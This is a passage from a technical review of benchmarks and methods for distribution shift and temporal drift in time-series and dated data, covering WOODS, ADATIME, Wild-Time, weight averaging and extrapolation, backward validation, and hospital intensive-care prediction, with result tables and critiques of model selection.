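For the first five datasets, the out-of-distribution score comes from training on all domains but one and testing on the one left out. The in-distribution score comes from training on every domain, including the one used for the test. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues point out that the simpler comparison, with accuracy on the training domains, can exaggerate the gap. A model may do well on its training domains by using a clue that doesn't help in other domains, and no method could reach that accuracy on the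 test domain.

In the last two datasets, every domain occurs in training. The in-distribution score is the average over domains, and the out-of-distribution score is the score on the worst domain. That domain may be harder than the others, so it may not be possible to close the gap between the two scores.

Gagnon-Audet and colleagues warn that their benchmarks are biased towards source domains, classification and brain signals. None of the seven real datasets tests a model on a period later than all its training data. The 12-point loss in sleep staging comes from a new recording machine, and the loss after a few years on the same machine could be larger or smaller.

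### Rewriting image methods for sequences

Because a recording can pass through several time domains, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues average the loss over the labelled moments that fall in each one. The risk of domain $d$ is

$$R^d(f) = \frac{1}{n^d}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|S^{d,i}|}\sum_{t \in S^{d,i}} \ell(f(X^i_{1:t}), Y^i_t)$$

where $S^{d,i}$ is the set of labelled moments in recording $i$ that fall in domain $d$, $X^i_{1:t}$ is the recording up to moment $t$, and $n^d$ is the number of recordings in the domain. Suppose a watch records someone's heart rate for 24 hours with one label an hour, 8 of them at night and 16 by day. The night risk averages the loss over 8 labels and the day risk over 16. The model's input at 7 a.m. still includes the preceding night, so time domains overlap in a way that photographs and sketches do not.

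These risks then go into each method's usual formula. Variance risk extrapolation (VREx), for instance, adds a penalty on the variance of the domain risks. If the night risk is 0.2 and the day risk 0.4, the variance is 0.01, and training lowers it by bringing the two risks together. Information-bottleneck ERM (IB-ERM) penalises the variance of the network's features within each domain, and spectral decoupling (SD) penalises large output scores, so neither compares one domain with another.

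Only VREx, GroupDRO and IB-ERM carried over to forecasting. SD, for example, did not. Its penalty discourages overconfident scores in classification, but it would pull an electricity forecast towards zero.

### Results on real recordings

On the five datasets that test new sources, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

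| Method | CAP | SEDFx | PCL | HHAR | LSA64 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.8 | 67.3 | 64.3 | 84.4 | 53.4 | 66.4 |
| IB-ERM | 63.2 | 69.5 | 64.4 | 83.5 | 57.3 | 67.6 |
| SD | 60.8 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 85.6 | 50.7 | 66.2 |
| GroupDRO | 62.0 | 65.2 | 64.8 | 84.2 | 46.3 | 64.5 |
| IRM | 58.7 | 62.7 | 63.9 | 82.9 | 45.0 | 62.6 |
| VREx | 48.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 | 83.2 | 46.8 | 59.6 |

The three remaining methods averaged between 62.0 and 66.1. Only IB-ERM beat ERM on average, mainly because of its gains on the sign-language videos and the age groups. Even on the sign-language videos, it recovered only 4 of the 33 points that ERM lost on new signers.

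IRM did 4 points worse than ERM, and VREx did 7 points worse. One possible reason is that each test leaves only two to four domains for training, which may be too few for IRM's guarantee to apply. With so few, a method can also equalise the risks by doing worse on the easier domains.

On electricity demand, the error in the worst month or holiday was 397 for ERM, 394 for IB-ERM, 409 for GroupDRO and 415 for VREx. These differences are small compared with the gap between the worst domain and the average.

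When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, IRM scored 55.9% on the emotion data and ERM scored 57.7%. When they chose by accuracy on the worst domain, IRM scored 58.9% and ERM 56.3%. The order of the two methods changed with the selection rule, but it could also be chance, since the standard errors reach 3 points.

### Spurious-Fourier and the choice of model

The synthetic datasets show the effect of the selection rule much more clearly. Each example in Spurious-Fourier is a half-second signal that combines a slow wave, at 2 or 4 cycles per second, with a fast wave, at 7 or 9, and the network has to assign it to one of two classes. The fast wave indicates the right class 75% of the time in every domain. The slow wave does so 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The slow wave is right 85% of the time in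 the pooled training data, so ERM learns to use it.

The network can learn the fast wave. When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues trained it on all three domains, the slow wave matched the label in only 60% of the pooled data, and accuracy rose to 74.5%, almost the maximum possible from the fast wave.

The other two synthetic datasets use short videos of coloured handwritten digits. The network must predict whether the sum of the current and previous digits is odd or even, and the colour is the misleading clue. In one dataset, the colour's reliability differs between videos. In the other, it changes within each video, from 90% in the first labelled frame to 80% in the second and 10% in the third.

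For each method, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues trained 20 networks with random settings, chose one, and repeated the search three times. When they chose the network using held-out data from the training domains, every method scored between 9% and 11% on all three datasets, while guessing would have given 50%. When they used data from the test domain instead, the scores, in per cent, were as follows:

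| Method | Spurious-Fourier | Colour varies between videos | Colour varies within videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.1 | 30.3 | 28.6 |
| IB-ERM | 18.6 | 28.1 | 33.7 |
| GroupDRO | 21.5 | 33.5 | 24.8 |
| IRM | 58.8 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| VREx | 63.7 | 49.7 | 50.6 |

The training runs of IRM and VREx on Spurious-Fourier therefore included networks that had mostly stopped using the slow wave. Validation on the training domains could not identify them, because a network that relies on the slow wave is right 85% of the time on those domains and one that relies on the fast wave is right 75% of the time, even though the second network is better on the test domain.

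Gagnon-Audet and colleagues say that choosing a model by its score on the test domain is never valid in practice, and they do so only to study what the methods can learn. With a new hospital or a new wearer, one could label a few cases and choose on those. If the test domain is next year, the outcomes needed to score 20 candidate models do not exist when someone has to pick one. Once those outcomes are known, they can guide the choice for the following year, but the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed again by then.

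Holding out a past period for validation works only if the misleading relation had already weakened enough in that period. In Spurious-Fourier, one could train on the domain where the slow wave is 90% reliable and validate on the one where it is 80% reliable, but the slow wave would still be more reliable than the fast wave, which is 75% reliable. Validation would favour the fast wave only if the slow wave's reliability had fallen below 75% in the held-out period.

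The videos with colours that change over time also show that invariance is not always the best goal. When the training data included all three labelled frames, accuracy on the third was 89.4%, although a network using only the digits could reach at most 75%. The network probably learned to read the colour in reverse in the third frame, since the reversal occurs at the same point in every video. A relation that changes on a known schedule can be more useful than one that never changes, provided the training data cover the schedule.

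Selection also matters on the real recordings, but less. Using the test domain to choose among the 20 networks raised ERM's average on the five datasets from 66.4% to 68.3%. This 1.9-point gain exceeds IB-ERM's lead over ERM, so a comparison that chose only one method's settings this way could easily reverse the order of the two.

### Adaptation with unlabelled recordings

WOODS tests domain generalisation, whereas *ADATIME* (Ragab, Eldele and colleagues, 2022) tests domain adaptation with unlabelled target recordings. It compares 11 methods, all using the same network, on five datasets. In four of them, a network trained on one person's recordings has to classify another person's activities or sleep stages. In the fifth, it has to detect machine faults under new operating conditions.

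The table gives F1 scores averaged over classes, so rare activities count as much as common ones. The results use the settings that did best on source data. DIRT-T is an adversarial method for images that also moves the boundary between classes away from dense groups of target examples.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Average of 11 methods | DANN | DIRT-T | Trained on labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
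| UCIHAR (activities) | 65.9 | 85.2 | 87.3 | 89.6 | 100.0 |
| WISDM (activities) | 48.6 | 53.3 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 98.0 |
| HHAR (activities) | 63.1 | 72.4 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 98.6 |
| SSC (sleep stages) | 51.7 | 59.7 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 72.1 |
| MFD (machine faults) | 72.5 | 77.8 | 80.9 | 91.3 | 99.4 |

Adaptation clearly helps here, by 5 to 19 points on average. The methods designed for images did at least as well as the three designed for time series. Ragab and colleagues suggest this is because every method works on the network's feature vector, whatever the input. Methods that take classes into account when aligning features also tended to do better than those that match only the overall feature distributions, which fits the theoretical result that matching overall distributions can pair the wrong classes.

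The experimental conditions also suit alignment methods. Ragab and colleagues assume that $P(y|x)$ is the same in source and target, and they left out people whose recordings lacked some of the activities, which removes the most extreme label shift. The smallest average gain was on WISDM, where the activities are unevenly represented. The unlabelled recordings used for adaptation came from the same person or operating condition as the test recordings, so the target domain did not change between adaptation and testing.

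Some of the published success of many of these methods comes from using target labels to choose settings. About half of the 11 original papers did this, including all three on time series. In the common test, choosing settings with target labels instead of source data raised the average score by between 0.9 points (sleep stages) and 5.9 points (machine faults). One method, DSAN, scored 81.7 on machine faults with target labels but 52.6 without them, which is 20 points below a network with no adaptation.

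Ragab and colleagues tried two compromises for choosing a model. Using five labelled target examples per class was almost as good as using full target labels on UCIHAR (86.9 against 87.9), but no better than using source data on WISDM. The second method needs no target labels. It reweights the source examples towards the target inputs and picks the model with the lowest weighted loss. This improved the choice on WISDM and for machine faults but worsened it on the other three datasets. For a drifting series, the nearest equivalent to the five labelled examples is a handful of outcomes that have recently become known, which reflect the recent past.

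### Using the phase of a signal

A method can also start from the structure of the signal. Any short stretch of a signal is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts). Mohapatra, Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Phase-driven Domain Generalizable Learning for Nonstationary Time Series*, argue that the phase carries information about how a signal's mean and variance change over time. Their method, PhASER, works in three steps:

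1. It adds a copy of every training recording in which each wave is shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The strength of each wave stays the same, but the mean and variance of the signal change at different moments than before.
2. It computes the magnitude and phase for successive short windows, and processes them in separate parts of the network.
3. It feeds the phase features into a later layer a second time, because the processing in between gradually removes information about the changes.

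PhASER needs no domain labels. Its accuracy on new people, averaged over three activity datasets, was 89%, against 83% for DIVERSIFY, 73% for DANN, 71% for GroupDRO and 57% for ERM. In sleep staging it reached 82% and ERM 47%. When Mohapatra and colleagues lengthened the recordings in one dataset to make them more non-stationary, the accuracy of an existing network fell, while PhASER's held up.

PhASER's 32-point lead over ERM on the activity data probably overstates its benefit. On HHAR, Mohapatra and colleagues' ERM network classified 47% of cases correctly after training on several people. Ragab and colleagues' network, trained on one person and not adapted, had an F1 score of 63 on the same dataset. The measures and networks differ, but the comparison suggests that the ERM baseline was weak. On gesture recognition from muscle signals, PhASER was only one point ahead of DIVERSIFY.

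More importantly for drift, all these tests were on new people. "Non-stationary" here refers to changes within a recording, which the training recordings also contain. The error bound that Mohapatra and colleagues offer in support covers unseen domains that are mixtures of the training domains, and a steady trend moves the data outside that set.

### Newer benchmarks on activity data

In benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, changing the training objective alone again rarely beat ERM by much, and results depended strongly on the network. Lu and colleagues found no method that was best throughout HAROOD, their benchmark on motion, muscle and stress sensors. ERM++, which adds parameter averaging during training to ERM, ranked first of 16 methods with a convolutional network and 14th with a Transformer. ANDMask, which updates only the parameters whose gradients agree across the training domains, ranked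 14th with the convolutional network and in the top three with the Transformer.

Window length also affected how the methods compared. In the tests that held out one quarter of each muscle recording, VREx was 13 points behind ERM with windows of 100 readings and half a point ahead with windows of 500. Two methods designed for activity recognition, LAG and DDLearn, ranked 12th and 15th with the convolutional network, far below their published results. Lu and colleagues caution that changes they made to the code for consistency may be partly responsible.

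*Deconfounding Causal Inference through Two-Branch Framework with Early-Forking* (2025), which proposes a new method for activity recognition, reports similar results for the older methods. On people in the USC-HAD dataset who were not in the training data, CORAL, GroupDRO and ANDMask all scored below ERM, and mixing pairs of training examples beat ERM by only 0.2%.

The largest study, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026), used 410,400 training runs on motion data from phones. Napoli and Borin tested models on unfamiliar datasets and on phones worn on a different part of the body. They varied the training objective, the network, its pretraining and its layers, separately and together. None of the 12 alternative objectives was significantly better than empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in either test, and several were significantly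 worse on unfamiliar datasets.

Combinations of methods did better. The best one for unfamiliar datasets reached 70.5%, against 67.6% for plain ERM. It combined ERM++ with a layer that builds new filters for each input from a set of learned templates. For new phone positions, the best combination added pretraining on unlabelled recordings and reached 52.5%, 4.9 points above plain ERM. These are the best of 260 combinations ranked by accuracy on the test data, so part of the gain may be luck. Both combinations still minimise average loss, as plain ERM does.

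Napoli and Borin also measured how much the choice of checkpoint affects accuracy. They saved each network every 100 steps during 10,000 steps of training, and compared the checkpoint that did best on the training domains with the one that did best on the test domain. For combinations that changed the objective, the pretraining and the layers together, selecting on the training domains gave an average gain over ERM of 2.3 points on unfamiliar datasets, 53% of the 4.3 points from selecting on the test domain. For new phone positions, the gains were 2.0 and 7.6 points, or 26%. Even a perfect selection rule would not recover all the rest, because the highest test accuracy among 100 checkpoints is partly due to chance.

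## Benchmarks that train on the past and test on later years

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad benchmark to test models on years later than all their training data, which WOODS does not do. It compares 13 training methods on six prediction tasks drawn from five datasets. Each example is a separate photograph, patient or text with a date, so the benchmark does not cover the dependence between neighbouring readings in a sensor signal.

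### How much ERM loses

The table gives ERM's scores in per cent. They are accuracies, except for deaths in hospital, where the score is the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. Random guessing would score 50 on that measure. "Same years" means held-out examples from the training years.

| Task | Training years | Test years | Same years | Later years | Later years, after training on all years |
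|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook portraits | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
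| Subject of a research paper from its title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

The average loss is 11.5 points, or 15% of the starting score. Yao and colleagues report a 20% drop in their abstract, which is more than these scores show.

The losses are probably larger than a typical user would see. To choose the year that separates training from testing, Yao and colleagues tried splits with 40% to 80% for training and kept the one with the largest drop for ERM. They also accepted only datasets where performance fell substantially and gradually, which excluded one on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, where it fell suddenly in 2017. Choosing datasets with gradual drift should, however, favour methods that learn from past change.

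Later examples might be harder than earlier ones. To check this, Yao and colleagues also trained ERM on data from all years and tested it on the same later years; the last column shows the results. On five tasks this recovered most of the loss, so drift is the likely cause. On the task of predicting returns to hospital, it lowered accuracy, so the 12-point loss there may have little to do with drift. The recovery on the other tasks may be overstated, because the test set contains every example from the later years and the model may have trained on some of them.

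The drop in performance does not always grow with time. Models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, perhaps because the later ones look more like portraits from before 1970. A method that assumes steady change in one direction would not fit these decades.

### Time windows in place of domain labels

Yao and colleagues apply GroupDRO, IRM and CORAL to data with dates but no domain labels by treating every run of $L$ consecutive time points as a domain. With $T$ time points, this gives $T-L+1$ overlapping domains. For example, six years of data and three-year windows give four domains: years 1–3, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–6. The adapted methods have a T added to their names, as in CORAL-T.

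The windows have the side effect of giving less weight to the latest year, which is probably the most like the future. Training draws equally from every window, and the latest year belongs to only one of them, while years 3 and 4 each belong to three. If all years are equally large, the latest year supplies one twelfth of the training examples, compared with one sixth under ERM.

Results also depend on whether the windows overlap. On satellite images, replacing overlapping windows with separate ones raised IRM-T from 45.0% to 49.7% and GroupDRO-T from 43.9% to 48.7%. On the portraits, the same change lowered IRM-T from 80.5% to 77.2%.

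### No method wins across the tasks

The next table gives scores on the later years for eight of the 13 methods. Fine-tuning trains on one period after another, so the latest period has the most influence. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same but penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier periods. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the network's weights from several points in training. LISA trains on blends of two examples with the same outcome.

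| Method | Portraits | Land use | Return to hospital | Death in hospital | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 | 44.3 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 50.3 |
| EWC | 80.1 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 |
| SWA | 84.3 | 54.1 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 44.4 |
| LISA | 83.7 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| CORAL-T | 77.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
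| GroupDRO-T | 77.1 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 76.9 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| IRM-T | 80.5 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 35.8 |

None of the 12 alternatives beat ERM on more than three of the six tasks. CORAL-T scored 77.98 on predicting deaths in hospital, against 72.89 for ERM, but 42.32 on classifying paper titles, against 45.94 for ERM. The gain on hospital deaths is uncertain because ERM's score on that task had a standard deviation of 9 points over three training runs, and CORAL-T scored a point lower than ERM in the worse of the two test periods.

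Fine-tuning did well on paper titles (50.31) but was 10 points behind ERM on land use. A possible reason is that relying on recent data helps when data are plentiful or change is fast, as the theory of training windows implies. There are a million training titles, but only 77,000 training images for 62 kinds of land use, and land use seems to change slowly, since ERM loses just 4 points on later images. Fine-tuning beat ERM on titles and lost to it on land use with all three networks tested on each task.

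### The latest model as a baseline

The success of fine-tuning on some tasks raises the question of whether one can do better than the latest model by using the models that came before it. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this under strict conditions. At each time step $t$ they fine-tuned the previous model on the new data and saved its weights $\theta_t$. They then tried to build a model for the future from the saved weights alone, without any future data, in three ways:

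- **Averaging** combines old models: $\tilde\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i$, where the factors $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1.
- **Shrinking** multiplies the latest weights by one number between 0 and 1: $\tilde\theta = \alpha\theta_t$. The reason for trying it is that the weights grow with repeated fine-tuning, which may make the model overconfident.
- **Extrapolation** continues the latest change: $\tilde\theta = \theta_t + \alpha(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$.

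Suppose a weight was 10 last month and is 12 now. Extrapolation gives 14 with $\alpha = 1$, 13 with $\alpha = 0.5$, and 11 with $\alpha = -0.5$, which is the average of the last two models.

$\alpha$ must also be chosen without future data. At each step, the procedure looks for the value that, applied to the models saved earlier, would have produced the best model for the current data, and uses that value for future data.

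This study uses monthly news data from 2012 to 2016 and tests up to 12 months ahead. The networks have 70 million and 770 million parameters and either predict text or summarise articles. The other tests use four of the Wild-Time tasks. The scores average over forecasts from every saved model with enough later data, rather than using a single split. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the Wild-Time tasks.

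| Method | Portraits | Land use | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6 | 32.3 | 70.6 | 47.3 |
| Shrinking | 92.6 | 32.3 | 70.6 | 47.3 |
| Averaging | 87.3 | 28.6 | 68.8 | 41.1 |
| Extrapolation | 81.8 | 12.5 | 66.3 | 40.7 |

None of the three consistently beat the latest model, and averaging and extrapolation were clearly worse. Shrinking lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on the news tasks, but the gains could be very small. For summaries over the next two years, perplexity was 7.56 with shrinking and 7.58 without. On the Wild-Time tasks, the procedure always chose a factor of 1.0, which leaves the model unchanged, so shrinking only matched the latest model.

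To see whether extrapolation could work at all, Madaan and colleagues also gave it an unfair advantage by choosing $\alpha$ for the summarisation task with data from the future. The best value was often below one or negative. Their ordinary search covered only values from −1 to 1, so if they used the same range here, a value below one was almost certain. The negative values are stronger evidence against extrapolation, because they mean a step back towards the previous model was better than any step forward.

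Part of the difficulty is that a network can make the same predictions with different weights, for example when two hidden units are swapped along with their connections. Two saved models can therefore differ for reasons other than a change in the data. Madaan and colleagues showed the effect in a synthetic test where the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs and the true weights followed a smooth cubic curve over time. Extrapolating the weights worked well for a linear regression, which has only one best set of weights. A small neural network fitted each period just as well, but extrapolating its weights failed.

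Starting each model from the previous one keeps neighbouring models closer together. This improved extrapolation on the news data, but not enough to beat the latest model.

The study did not test methods that forecast weights with a second network, such as DRAIN and Koodos, because they need too much computation for networks of this size. LoTiC avoids this by changing only a small matrix. Cai and colleagues report that it ranked first in nine of ten combinations of dataset and pretrained network, across four real, dated datasets. The comparison included a model trained only on the latest period. So tracking how the weights change may help if the method tightly restricts which weights can change.

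### Temporal Experts Averaging

Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, report gains from averaging old models, which made things worse for Madaan and colleagues. Their method, TEA, works as follows:

1. It trains one model on all past periods with ERM.
2. It fine-tunes this model on each period in turn, from the latest back to the earliest, with a penalty on changes to the weights. The result is one "expert" per period, and all of them stay close to the common starting point.
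3. It summarises how the experts differ in a few dimensions (ten for most tasks) and forecasts where the next period will lie, using a standard statistical model for time series.
4. It averages the experts' weights, giving more influence to those nearest the forecast.

If $d_i$ is the distance of expert $i$ from the forecast, its share is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{(d_{max} - d_i)^r}{\sum_j (d_{max} - d_j)^r}$$

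where $d_{max}$ is the largest distance. With three experts at distances 1, 2 and 3 and $r = 1$, the shares are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. With $r = 5$, the value used for the portraits, headlines and paper titles, they are 0.97, 0.03 and 0. TEA forecasts a position, but the final model is always a mixture of past experts and never goes beyond them.

TEA's average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 75.8%, against 72.7% for ERM. Liu and colleagues found that the expert for the latest period reached 74.1% on its own. Recency therefore accounts for nearly half of TEA's 3.1-point gain, and the rest of the method adds 1.7 points. The claimed improvement of "up to 69%" over earlier methods is a relative gain over an older method on one image benchmark, where that method scored 40% and ERM 64%.

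The order of the periods matters. When Liu and colleagues reversed the experts' shares, so that the least suitable experts had the most influence, accuracy fell to 70.1%, below ERM. When they shuffled the training periods, TEA kept almost all of its gain on the portraits (95.5%, against 96.0% in the right order and 88.5% for ERM), so most of the benefit there came from averaging models and little from forecasting the drift. On land use, TEA kept less than half of its gain (60.9%, against 62.5% in the right order and 59.8% for ERM).

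### Why the two studies disagree about averaging

Madaan and colleagues averaged models from a chain in which each model starts from the previous one, so an early model can be far from the current one. TEA's experts all start from a model trained on every year, and its formula gives the most distant experts little or no influence. TEA also needs the old data, whereas Madaan and colleagues assumed that only the old models remain. In a second test, Liu and colleagues let the periods arrive one at a time and kept 10% of the past data. TEA then averaged 72.5%, against 71.2% for plain training on each period in turn, and its gain fell to 1.2 points.

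The test years also differ. For the portraits, Liu and colleagues trained on photographs up to 1993, while Wild-Time's training data stops at 1970. The next table compares results, in per cent, on the four tasks that all three studies share. "Latest model" means a model fine-tuned on each period in order for Yao and Madaan, and the expert for the latest period for Liu.

| Task | Study | Test years | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Latest model |
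|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | Yao | 1971–2013 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 82.0 |
| Portraits | Madaan | Next 10, from each year | 92.1 | 90.2 | 88.6 | 92.6 |
| Portraits | Liu | 1994–2013 | 88.5 | 94.5 | 91.8 | 95.4 |
| Land use | Yao | 2013–2017 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 44.3 |
| Land use | Madaan | Next 6, from each year | 32.8 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 32.3 |
| Land use | Liu | 2015–2017 | 59.8 | 54.9 | 51.4 | 60.5 |
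| Headlines | Yao | 2016–2018 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 69.6 |
| Headlines | Madaan | Next 3, from each year | 69.4 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 70.6 |
| Headlines | Liu | 2016–2018 | 71.5 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 71.3 |
| Paper titles | Yao | 2017–2022 | 45.9 | 35.8 | 42.3 | 50.3 |
| Paper titles | Madaan | Next 6, from each year | 42.8 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 47.3 |
| Paper titles | Liu | 2016–2022 | 52.4 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 54.6 |

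IRM and CORAL never beat ERM outside the portraits. On the portraits, IRM was 6 points ahead of ERM in one study and 2 points behind in another, so its value depends on the set-up even there. Gradient interpolation did best on the portraits in the tests by Liu and colleagues, with 96.4%. It did badly on the larger datasets, where they applied it only to the final layer and skipped its fine-tuning stage because a single pass of the full method could take 400 hours of computing.

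The latest model beat ERM in eight of the 12 rows, including all three for paper titles. It lost badly only once, on land use in Wild-Time. This makes it a good baseline for any method meant to handle drift. Comparing a new method with ERM alone can't separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of using recent data.

The length of ERM's training also affects the comparison. On paper titles, ERM reached 45.9% in Wild-Time, where Yao and colleagues trained it for 6,000 steps of 64 titles, which covers at most 384,000 of the million available. It reached 52.4% on almost the same years when Liu and colleagues went through all their training titles five times. This 6.5-point gap is larger than the 4.4 points by which fine-tuning beat ERM in Wild-Time. Recency still helped after the longer training, but the gain was smaller, at 2.2 points.

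### Where to put the validation data

The usual practice is to train on older data and hold out the newest for model selection, because this imitates the real task of predicting later data. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) found two problems with this practice. They used dated tables from the TabReD benchmark, which includes insurance records, delivery times and weather.

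Suppose the records run from 2016 to 2025 and the model will be used in 2026. If 2024 and 2025 are used for validation, the training data end two years before the model goes into use, a gap called the training lag. Validation also tests the model one and two years after its training data end, but the model will be used three years after. Settings that work best one or two years ahead may not be best three years ahead, which Cai and Ye call validation bias.

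Across three kinds of neural network, removing the lag while keeping the same validation and test data improved scores by 1.62% on average. Reducing the bias while keeping the same training data improved them by 0.59%. Removing the lag helped most, by 2.19%, for a network that predicts by looking up similar past cases, since it can then look up more recent ones.

Their solution is to validate backwards. In the example, this means holding out 2016 and 2017 and training on 2018 to 2025. The training data then run up to the present, and the gap between training and validation data is about as long as the gap between training and test data. Compared with the usual split, this improved the average score of each of the 11 methods they tried by between 0.75% and 3.50%, with an average gain of 2.18%. The models and their training losses were unchanged.

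Choosing the validation data at random from all past years did equally well on average (2.17%). The test data still came from the future, so this does not invalidate the scores as shuffling a series before splitting it would. Random splitting did make results less stable, with the standard deviation between runs rising by 154% on average, compared with 17% for backward validation. For overlapping windows from one series, it would also bring back the problem of near-copies in the validation set.

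Backward validation assumes that change looks roughly the same forwards and backwards in time. Cai and Ye support this by measuring the distance between periods in their data, which has trends and regular weekly and yearly cycles. The assumption would be poor for electricity demand during the spread of home batteries. The earliest years contain almost no batteries, so validating on them would favour a model that does well without batteries.

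In the same measurements, the networks' internal features had lost most of the long cycles and the trend. Adding the date as a plain number did not help, and splitting it into year, month, day and so on made results slightly worse. Representing the date as waves with daily, weekly, monthly and yearly periods, plus a linear trend, improved three networks by 0.54% on average. The waves give the model information about time that alignment would tend to remove.

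### Few time points and one history

Dated benchmarks usually contain very few time points. To protect patients' privacy, the hospital data in Wild-Time give dates only as three-year blocks, two for training and two for testing. A straight line fits any two points, so a trend fitted to the two training blocks cannot be checked without a third. The headlines have four training years, so a method has only three year-to-year changes from which to learn how the distribution moves. Madaan and colleagues know of no public dataset besides their news articles that offers monthly data on this scale, and Liu and colleagues found no large dataset with continuous dates.

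Each dataset also contains a single history. The standard deviations in these studies come from repeating the training with different random numbers, so they measure how much a result depends on the training run, not whether the same method would do best in another decade or another hospital. All the hospital records come from one medical centre in Boston and end in 2019. Testing more networks on the same dataset does not add histories, so the ten combinations of network and dataset in which Cai and colleagues tested LoTiC on real data amount to at most four independent tests.

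Testing from many starting years, as Madaan and colleagues did, makes a result depend less on one choice of split. But with a ten-year horizon, two consecutive starting years share nine of their ten test years. The portraits cover 84 years, so they contain at most eight test decades that do not overlap.

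## Hospital records and prediction systems in use

Hospitals keep dated records for many years, so researchers can train a model on early admissions and see when, how and by how much its predictions go wrong on later ones. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used such records to compare domain generalisation and adaptation with ERM. The records came from intensive care patients at the Boston medical centre that also supplies the data for Wild-Time's hospital tasks.

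### Intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2019

Guo and colleagues sorted the patients into four groups by year of admission (2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019). Each group had 9,000 to 10,300 patients, and each patient appeared only once. Four hours after admission, a neural network predicted four outcomes from diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and other entries in the record. The outcomes were death in hospital within a week, a stay of more than three further days, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within a week, and mechanical ventilation within a day. The main score was the AUROC, the ranking measure that Wild-Time uses for deaths in hospital, here on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

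The network trained with ERM on 2008–2010 data degraded most on sepsis, where its AUROC fell by 0.090 in 2017–2019. It also degraded clearly on long stays, but less on death and ventilation. In Wild-Time, by contrast, ERM lost 18 points on predicting deaths, so the size of the loss probably depends on the inputs and the model as well as the years.

Guo and colleagues then trained on 2008–2016 and tested on 2017–2019. For domain generalisation they used IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL, adversarial alignment as in DANN, and a method that matches the distribution of predictions between periods. For adaptation they gave the last three of these methods between 100 and 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019. Every method's AUROC was within 0.050 of that of ERM trained on the same years. Some were significantly better and others significantly worse, and the number of unlabelled patients made no meaningful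 difference.

More recent outcomes did help ERM, whose AUROC rose by up to 0.049 when its training data was extended from 2008–2010 to 2008–2016. A model trained on 2017–2019 scored up to 0.071 higher than the 2008–2016 model, though not on every outcome. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the 2017–2019 model could not have been available in time, so it only indicates how much accuracy was lost to drift.

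The methods resembled ERM partly because validation on held-out patients from 2014–2016 tended to select small values for the weight that controls how strongly each method changes training. Larger weights brought no gain, so the small weights do not fully explain the results.

Guo and colleagues also expressed the sepsis results as errors per 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with the alarm threshold set at a predicted risk of 10%.

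| Training | Test years | Missed cases, of 11 | False alarms, of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| ERM, 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| ERM, 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| Adversarial alignment, 2008–2016 plus 1,500 unlabelled patients | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| ERM, 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Adding six more years of outcomes removed two missed cases and three false alarms, and alignment removed one further false alarm. The model trained on 2017–2019 missed one more case than the model trained on 2008–2016 but raised six fewer false alarms. At a fixed threshold, these counts depend on how high the predicted risks are overall and how well the model ranks patients.

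The fall in AUROC also shows that something about the patients, their care or their records must have changed. The AUROC measures how often the model scores a patient with sepsis above one without it. Sepsis fell from 12.7% to 10.6% of patients in these data, but this label shift alone cannot have lowered the AUROC, because both kinds of patient would have looked the same as before.

### Correct ranking with wrong probabilities

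Label shift damages calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If an outcome's frequency moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and nothing else changes, the correct odds for every patient change by the same factor:

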